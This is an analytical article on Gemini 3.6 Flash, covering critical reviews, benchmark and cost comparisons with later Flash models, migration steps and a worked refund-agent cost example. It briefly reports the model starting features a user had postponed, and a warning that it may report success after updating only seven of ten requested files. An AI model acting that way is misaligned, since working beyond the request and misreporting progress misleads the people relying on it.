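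Geeky Gadgets published an unfavorable and a favorable article about the model, both by Horsey. The first, on 22 July, relayed the views of the YouTube channel Universe of AI and called the update incremental and the model weaker than Luna and Grok. Nine days later, *Google Introduces Gemini 3.6 Flash with 17% Less Token Usage* drew on another channel, AI Grid, and described the model as indispensable for organizations balancing computing power and cost. Neither article reports a test by Horsey. The first, which also contains the "276 to 97" error, lists minimal progress in coding as a weakness, even though the model's DeepSWE score had risen by 12 percentage points.

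### Complaints about Google

Much of the criticism was about a different model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had not yet released. Constantin's article was headlined with the complaint that Google had released three cheap models "but not the one that matters". Google said at the launch that it was still testing 3.5 Pro with partners and would release it when it was ready. According to Axios, Bloomberg had reported a week earlier that the model was months behind schedule. APPSO, citing Bloomberg and other outlets, added that the model's coding had fallen short of Google's expectations.

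The Pro model's delay was a problem for customers who wanted to send their hardest requests to a stronger Gemini model. Sébastien also argued that a company's best model helps sell its cheaper ones by showing what the company can do. But the delay doesn't make 3.6 Flash any worse at tasks such as reading invoices or fixing bugs.

This complaint is also out of date, because customers who need a stronger Gemini model can now get one. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to paying API developers in October, as Ezz (2026) noted in *Gemini 3.8 Flash Tested*, a review for the agency MPG ONE.

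Complaints about Google as a supplier have held up better over time. On Hacker News, a developer with a price-sensitive application described paying more each time Google retired a Flash-Lite model and they had to move to the next. The price per million output tokens rose from $0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to $2.50 for 3.5 Flash-Lite. Others explained that changing models can mean retuning a whole workflow, because it may depend on unnoticed behavior of the old model. Google later withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash from the API eight weeks after releasing it, so anyone building on a Flash model can expect to repeat their tests often.

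Several people in the thread were angry about Antigravity and its subscriptions. One said Google had driven their company away by phasing out a plan without a proper replacement. These complaints matter to teams using the model through Antigravity, but much less to teams calling it through the API.

### What people found when they used it

In the Google developer forum thread *Flash 3.6 Is WORSE than 3.5*, a user who had agents write nearly all the code for a personal project agreed that the new model was faster but found it less reliable. It often started on features the user had explicitly postponed. In one case it began writing a battery monitor for software running on a virtual machine with no battery. Google had advertised fewer unwanted edits, so buyers would expect the opposite.

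The same user doubted that the model was cheaper, because it needed more runs to finish a job. At the average costs per task that Artificial Analysis measured, 18% more runs would cancel the saving, but the user didn't publish a count of runs. Another member blamed Antigravity for spoiling the model's output and suggested testing through the API. Antigravity could explain poor results in general, but it doesn't easily explain why the newer model did worse, since the user ran both models there.

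XCSme, a Hacker News user who publishes results on the site aibenchy, found that 3.6 Flash was a bit smarter than 3.5 Flash but used more tokens and cost more. XCSme suspected that any savings would come on long tasks, where more reasoning might avoid some tool calls. The aibenchy result in the earlier discussion of short tasks came from the same site, so this isn't new evidence against Google's claims. Another user was skeptical of the site's rankings, which put 3.6 Flash at medium above GPT-5.6 Sol at high.

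Another user, maxdo, called the model's mix of speed, price and quality "a new golden intersection" but wasn't sure it was as good as Grok 4.5. The comment doesn't describe any tasks, so it is hard to know who else would reach the same conclusion.

In July, Ezz gave 3.6 Flash five short tasks and ran each once through the API. The model found both bugs in a function, wrote a correct parser, solved a math problem and followed a set of writing rules. It lost points only on a task about facts and scored 4.35 out of 5. 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 4.40. At July prices, the set cost 8.78 cents with 3.6 Flash and 0.54 cents with Flash-Lite, so a customer with simple, well-specified jobs should try the smaller model first.

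The facts task asked for the prices of three recent AI models. 3.6 Flash replied that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 did not exist. Ezz saw this as evidence that its knowledge cutoff is earlier than March 2026, the date Google gives. But GPT-5.6 was new in July, so training data up to March couldn't have included it, though the model was still wrong to deny that it existed. Stronger evidence of a gap comes from Sébastien, who mentioned that testers had found the model lacked information about well-documented events in 2025. He also warned that web search may not fully fix this, because a model with outdated information searches for outdated terms. Putting the current product names in the prompt should help.

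The programmer Simon Willison posted the new models' drawings of a pelican riding a bicycle, his usual quick test. One Hacker News reader thought 3.6 Flash's pelican was among the best yet, while another noticed that part of the bicycle's frame was missing and the rest passed through the bird. Such drawings are little evidence of how a model will handle a company's documents or code. Willison's *llm-gemini 0.33* (2026), a software release note from August, lists added support for 3.6 Flash but does not review the model.

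APPSO also collected complaints from people who had tried the new models. Conor Dart used Antigravity to make a game and found that the wood textures looked worse and the marble was still unusable. Another user, Balder, said that all three new models were worse than 3.5 Flash and complained about poor images and videos, odd Chinese wording and calls to the wrong tools. 3.6 Flash can't generate images or videos, so the complaint about those must concern something else in Google's products. Balder is also unlikely to have tested all three models, because Google had limited 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners. The complaints about wording and tools could still be right, but they need examples.

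### How to weigh a review

A review is most useful when it uses tasks and settings like the reader's own, repeats each test, and compares the model with one the reader might use. The Chinese technology site Leikeji published one of the more detailed hands-on reviews, under a heading about "modest gains". It gave 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash the same prompts at the default medium thinking level, and both models answered two problems correctly.

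| Problem | Tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Tokens, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the seating order of five people | 3,707 | 2,338 | −37% |
| Split a bill with discounts, coupons and tax | 4,081 | 3,505 | −14% |

Both problems need only one answer, with no files to edit or tools to call. They are relevant to someone building a question-answering service, but they don't test whether the model saves tokens over a long coding job.

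**Settings.** Using the same prompts and the default level for both models makes the comparison fair, and relevant to applications left on the default.

Leikeji reports one result per model for each problem, which is too few to measure a token saving. The larger gap was on the seating puzzle, where 3.5 Flash used 59% more tokens than 3.6 Flash. Chance could explain even that gap, because when Jacey sent one request to 3.6 Flash three times, the highest count of thinking tokens was 63% above the lowest. Jacey's larger set of short tasks showed no token saving at the medium setting.

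3.5 Flash was the right comparison for someone deciding whether to upgrade in July. Leikeji also tried DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper Chinese model, which took 113 seconds to split the bill, twelve times as long as the 9.4 seconds 3.6 Flash took. Leikeji estimated that DeepSeek used ten times as many tokens at a thirtieth of the price per token, so it would have cost about a third as much. That might suit an overnight job but not a customer waiting for a reply.

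Leikeji attributed 3.6 Flash's extra speed to shorter reasoning, not faster generation. But on the bill problem, 3.6 Flash took 24% less time than 3.5 Flash while using only 14% fewer tokens, so it must have generated tokens faster too.

Leikeji then asked 3.6 Flash to build a website. It produced a working page in about a minute, while GPT-5.6 Luna took about ten minutes to make a more elaborate one. Leikeji thought the result was good enough for a prototype but would need designers and developers before launch. The review shows no page by 3.5 Flash, so readers can't judge from it whether 3.6 Flash builds websites better than 3.5 Flash.

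The same questions help with the other hands-on reports.

| Tester | Task | Thinking level | Runs per task | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ezz | Five short tasks | Not given for 3.6 Flash | 1 | Other Flash models |
| XCSme | Short benchmark questions | Medium and high | Not given | 3.5 Flash and rivals |
| Forum user | A personal coding project | Not given | Not given | 3.5 Flash |
| Conor Dart | A game | Not given | Not given | Not given |

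Ezz's later comparison with 3.7 Flash probably measured 3.8 Flash twice, because Ezz ran the test through the API on 11 October, three days after Google began sending requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. This doesn't affect the July results for 3.6 Flash.

None of these testers published token counts for long coding jobs, where Google claims the largest savings. Their reports are more useful for identifying problems to test for, such as the model working on postponed features or falsely claiming that a product doesn't exist.

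## Choosing between it and other Flash models, and moving an application to it

For most new work in December 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash is a better choice than Gemini 3.6 Flash. The prices are the same, but 3.8 Flash at its low thinking level matched 3.6 Flash at its high level for less money. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is cheaper still for simple, high-volume jobs. 3.6 Flash makes sense for an application that already runs well on it, or for one that uses the minimal thinking level, which 3.8 Flash doesn't have.

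The table uses Artificial Analysis's figures from August and September, at the introductory price. The firm didn't publish a new cost or time for 3.6 Flash in those months, so the last row is calculated from its comparisons.

| Model and thinking level | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 59 | $0.58 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 57 | $0.41 | — |
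| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 52 | $0.24 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, high | 56 | $0.40 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, medium | 53 | $0.26 | — |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, high | 52 | about $0.34 (inferred) | about 2.4 (inferred) |

The September scores come from version 4.2 of the index, according to the website Tabbit.

### Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite

Google released Flash-Lite on the same day as 3.6 Flash. At launch, Artificial Analysis scored Flash-Lite at 36 on the index and 3.6 Flash at 50. Flash-Lite averaged 13,000 output tokens and 0.6 minutes per task, and it cost $0.09 per task, compared with $0.50 for 3.6 Flash.

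The gap in ability is widest on agent work. Flash-Lite scored 53.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with the 78.0% Google reported for 3.6 Flash. On the office-work test GDPval-AA, it was 281 points behind, which means judges would prefer its work only about 17% of the time. Google recommends Flash-Lite for extracting data from documents, producing structured data and running small subtasks for a larger agent. It scored about as well as 3.6 Flash on Ezz's five short tasks, which were also simple and well specified.

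Google has not discounted Flash-Lite, so Flash-Lite's price advantage over 3.6 Flash is unusually small in December. An input token costs 2.5 times as much with 3.6 Flash as with Flash-Lite, and an output token costs 1.5 times as much. In January those ratios go back to 5 and 3. A team that tried both models in the autumn and decided that Flash-Lite's savings didn't justify the loss of quality has reason to repeat the cost comparison with January prices.

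By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* listed the model at 12 points and $0.69 per task, but this was on a newer, much harder version of the index.

### Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash

Gemini 3.7 Flash was much better than 3.6 Flash at agent and document tasks. The table combines results from Google's model cards and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*. A dash means those sources give no score.

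| Test | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long coding tasks) | 48.6% | 65.3% | — |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real projects) | 58.7% | 60.4% | 61.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 78.0% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 17.0% | 30.4% | — |
| OSWorld-2.0 (long computer jobs) | 33.8% | 47.9% | — |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 22.0% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
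| CharXiv, no tools (charts) | 85.2% | 84.5% | 86.2% |

3.8 Flash improved on 3.7 Flash by less than 3.7 Flash improved on 3.6 Flash. Its clearest gain here is on Terminal-Bench, but that gain is uncertain because Google Cloud lists 3.7 Flash at 81.6% and Google DeepMind lists it at 85.8%. A team that mainly uses 3.6 Flash to read charts would gain almost nothing from moving to either 3.7 or 3.8 Flash.

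Gemini API customers can no longer choose 3.7 Flash, since Google sends requests for it to 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* warns that the model may use more tokens, especially at higher thinking levels, and still suggests 3.7 Flash to customers who care most about efficiency. Only enterprise customers who still have access to 3.7 Flash can follow that suggestion. Others can save tokens by lowering the thinking level.

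Artificial Analysis measured 3.8 Flash at 48,000 output tokens per task at the high setting, 30% more than 3.7 Flash, which therefore used about 37,000. In July, on an earlier version of the index, 3.6 Flash used 23,000. Each new model scored higher partly because it wrote more, which reversed some of the saving Google had promoted in 3.6 Flash.

The extra spending can still be worthwhile on difficult work. 3.8 Flash at medium costs about 20% more per index task than 3.6 Flash at high. If the same were true on DeepSWE, 3.8 Flash at medium would need to solve just under 60% of the tasks to match 3.6 Flash's cost per solved task. It probably does, since 3.7 Flash solved 65.3% and 3.8 Flash at medium scored slightly above 3.7 Flash on the index. 3.8 Flash at high is harder to justify on token costs alone. At 70% more per task, it would need to solve about 83%, more than any model on LLM Reference's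 November list.

### The claim that 3.7 Flash costs 30% less

When 3.7 Flash came out, Artificial Analysis reported that it cost $0.40 per task at the high setting, 30% less than 3.6 Flash. That comparison appears to use 3.7 Flash's introductory price and 3.6 Flash's list price.

If 3.7 Flash's $0.40 is 30% less than 3.6 Flash's cost, 3.6 Flash must have cost about $0.57. That is plausible as a list-price figure, since 3.6 Flash cost $0.50 at list price in July on a slightly different set of tests. It is much too high for a discounted figure, because the same work would then have cost $1.14 at list price, more than double July's result. But Google DeepMind gave both models the same introductory price in August, half the list price. At that price, 3.6 Flash would cost about $0.29, less than 3.7 Flash's $0.40.

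The September article allows a second estimate. The article put the cost of 3.8 Flash on its low setting, $0.24, at 30% less than that of 3.6 Flash on high, so 3.6 Flash cost about $0.34. The firm seems to have used the introductory price for both models this time. If $0.34 were based on the list price, 3.6 Flash would have become a third cheaper to run since July for no obvious reason.

By these estimates, 3.7 Flash cost 17% to 40% more per task than 3.6 Flash at equal prices and at the high level. It also produced more output, which is consistent with a higher cost. The size of the gap is uncertain because both estimates depend on rounded percentages.

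3.7 Flash could still save money at a lower thinking level. At medium it scored 53 and cost $0.26, slightly better and cheaper than 3.6 Flash at high. 3.8 Flash at low now serves the same purpose. It probably costs 30% less than 3.6 Flash, though the saving would be about 16% if the $0.29 estimate is right.

The claim that 3.8 Flash at its low setting takes a third of the time needs more caution. It implies about 2.4 minutes per task for 3.6 Flash, which took 1.3 minutes in July. Either the revised tests take longer or Google was running 3.6 Flash more slowly by September. If slower servers were the cause, 3.8 Flash's speed advantage could shrink again.

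### Gemini 4 Hydrogen and the future of 3.6 Flash

3.8 Flash is the last general-purpose model that Google released under the Flash name. On 12 November Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Techkoll's *Google lanserar Gemini 4 Hydrogen, som ersätter Flash och körs i Search* (2026) describes as the replacement for the Flash series. Techkoll cites a score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above the larger Gemini 4 Argon. When Argon was released in September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put it 12 points ahead of 3.8 Flash at high. The index has changed since then, but Hydrogen is very likely well ahead of 3.8 Flash, and further ahead of 3.6 Flash.

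From January, Hydrogen will cost the same per token as 3.6 and 3.8 Flash. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) points out that the choice will then depend on which model does a job in fewer tokens. It also reports Google's claim that Hydrogen is 2.5 times faster than 3.8 Flash. A project launching in 2027 should include Hydrogen in its tests. Hydrogen's default thinking level is high, while 3.6 and 3.8 Flash default to medium, so comparing them at their default settings would make Hydrogen look more expensive than it needs to be.

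As of 3 December, Google had set a retirement date for 3.6 Flash on its enterprise platform but not on the Gemini API. Google's developer guide describes the model as a previous-generation release that is still available for production use.

The lack of a date is only mildly reassuring, because Google announced the withdrawal of 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash in its release notes on the day it took effect. For other models, according to Releasebot, Google gave users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash about four weeks' notice, and users of Argon two. In all these cases Google redirects requests to another model, so applications mostly keep running but can change in behavior and cost.

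### Choosing a thinking level

On 3.8 Flash, moving from low to medium adds 17 cents per index task and 5 points, while moving from medium to high adds another 17 cents but only 2 points. Medium is therefore a sensible place to start, and high is worth paying for only on tasks that medium gets wrong.

There are no comparable index results for 3.6 Flash at its lower levels. Jacey's short tests suggest using minimal or low for classification and simple extraction, and at least low for anything that has to recover from a failed tool call. For video, Google Cloud recommends that 3.8 Flash users choose low to search a transcript, medium to summarize a lecture, and high to detect split-second movements or reason across more than an hour of footage. The same settings are a reasonable first guess for 3.6 Flash.

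An application can use a different level for each request. A coding agent might use low to summarize a log and high to diagnose a bug that remains after a first attempt to fix it. A higher level isn't worth paying for if a lower one solves as many of the test tasks.

### Moving to 3.6 Flash

Moving an application to Gemini 3.6 Flash mostly means deleting settings that the model no longer accepts. Google offers an add-on for coding agents that can make the changes automatically, but a developer still needs to know what to check. The following steps draw on Google's guide and Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash*.

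1. Change the model name to `gemini-3.6-flash` and update Google's software library. An application that still requests `gemini-3.5-flash` gives no sign of a problem, because Google redirects its requests. The name `gemini-flash-latest` is also risky, because Google changes which model it points to.

2. On the enterprise platform, check the region. Google Cloud offered 3.5 Flash in regions across the Americas, Europe and Asia Pacific, but it offers 3.6 Flash only through a global endpoint and two broad ones, for the US and the EU. A company that must keep its processing in Asia may have no suitable option.

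3. Replace `thinking_budget`, the older numerical setting, with `thinking_level`, and state the level even if it is medium. A wrong level produces no error, only a change in cost, speed or quality. An application moving from Gemini 3.1 Pro without a stated level drops from high to medium. One moving to Flash-Lite drops to minimal.

4. Remove `temperature`, `top_p` and `top_k`, which used to control how much randomness went into the model's choice of words. The API now ignores them. Google Cloud gives the default temperature as 1.0, so an application that used 0 to get consistent answers may start giving different answers to the same question. To limit this, developers can write explicit rules into the instructions and use a JSON schema (a fixed template for the output). A schema makes the format consistent but can't guarantee the same content every time. Google plans to make later generations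 of models reject these settings, so leaving them in the code stores up an error for the next move.

5. Remove frequency and presence penalties, which discouraged a model from repeating itself. These cause an immediate error, so they are easy to find.

6. Remove prefilled model turns. Some developers used to write the start of the model's answer themselves, for example by ending a request with the word "Translation:" in the model's name. The API now returns a 400 error, meaning that it rejects the request as invalid. Adding an empty user message at the end doesn't help, because Google ignores empty turns. An instruction to return only the translation does the same job. The code that resumes an interrupted answer deserves its own test, since it may send a prefilled turn only after a timeout and so pass every ordinary test.

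7. Check how the harness returns tool results. Each result must have the same identifier and name as the model's tool call, and the number of results must match the number of calls. If the model asks for three files and the harness returns two, the request breaks this rule. The harness must also send back the model's thought signatures unchanged. These are coded records of its earlier reasoning, and invalid ones now cause errors.

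8. Look for prompts that make the model write structured text, such as an XML status update, just before a tool call. These occasionally fail with the error `Malformed_Function_Call`. Because the failure is intermittent, one successful run proves little. Google Cloud recommends giving the model a separate `update` function for its notes. Asking for the notes under Markdown headings is a simpler alternative.

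9. Add design instructions if the application builds web pages. Without them, the usual symptom is a page that works but looks plain or inconsistent.

Moving from 3.6 Flash to 3.8 Flash requires two more changes. The newer model has no minimal level and returns an error if a request includes `candidate_count`, the setting for requesting several alternative answers.

Once the requests work, the remaining problems are changes in behavior. 3.6 Flash takes fewer steps than 3.5 Flash, and Google Cloud warns that it can stop too early in long conversations. For example, an agent asked to update ten files might report success after seven. Comparing the final state with the original request catches this. The model also runs extra diagnostic scripts on simple jobs, which raises the number of tool calls.

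Agents with many tools can also save input tokens after the move. In November, Google added a preview feature for 3.6 Flash and later models that loads a tool's description only when the model needs it. Without it, an agent with 100 tools would send all 100 descriptions on every turn. The feature works only in Google's Interactions API, one of the two ways to send requests to Gemini, so some applications would need further changes to use it.

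Before moving all its users to a new setup, a team should run the old and new setups on the same tasks and record how many each solves, the tokens billed and the time taken. It can then send a small share of real requests to the new setup and watch for errors that the tests missed. A team moving from 3.6 Flash to 3.8 Flash can switch back if something goes wrong.

### A worked choice

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to draft decisions on 20,000 refund requests a month. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and checks the shop's policy. Staff review the drafts later in the day, so a few extra seconds per draft don't matter. Correcting a wrong draft takes about two minutes and costs $1.

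The shop now uses 3.6 Flash at medium and wants to choose a model for 2027. It tests four setups on 100 past requests whose correct outcomes it knows, running each request three times. The results below are invented and assume 10,000 fresh and 20,000 cached input tokens per request at January's prices.

| Setup | Output tokens per request | Wrong drafts | Monthly tokens | Monthly corrections | Total |
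|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite, low | 1,200 | 18% | $132 | $3,600 | $3,732 |
| 3.6 Flash, medium | 1,600 | 7% | $600 | $1,400 | $2,000 |
| 3.8 Flash, low | 1,200 | 7% | $540 | $1,400 | $1,940 |
| 3.8 Flash, medium | 2,800 | 5% | $780 | $1,000 | $1,780 |

Flash-Lite has by far the lowest token cost but the highest total cost once corrections are included. It would be cheaper overall than 3.6 Flash only if correcting a draft cost less than about 21 cents, which might be true if software could detect and fix the errors.

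3.8 Flash at medium has the highest token bill but the lowest total cost. In 300 runs, it produced 15 wrong drafts (5%), compared with 21 (7%) at low, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Medium costs less overall if its true error rate is more than 1.2 percentage points below low's, so the shop should test both levels on more requests. Running another 1,000 past requests once at each level would cost about $33 in tokens at December's prices.

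Meanwhile, the shop can move to 3.8 Flash at low. This saves only $60 a month over 3.6 Flash, too little to justify much engineering work. But the request format is nearly the same, and moving now lets the shop compare the two models while Google still offers both. The shop should also include Hydrogen, at low and medium, in the larger test, because output tokens will cost the same with all three models from January.
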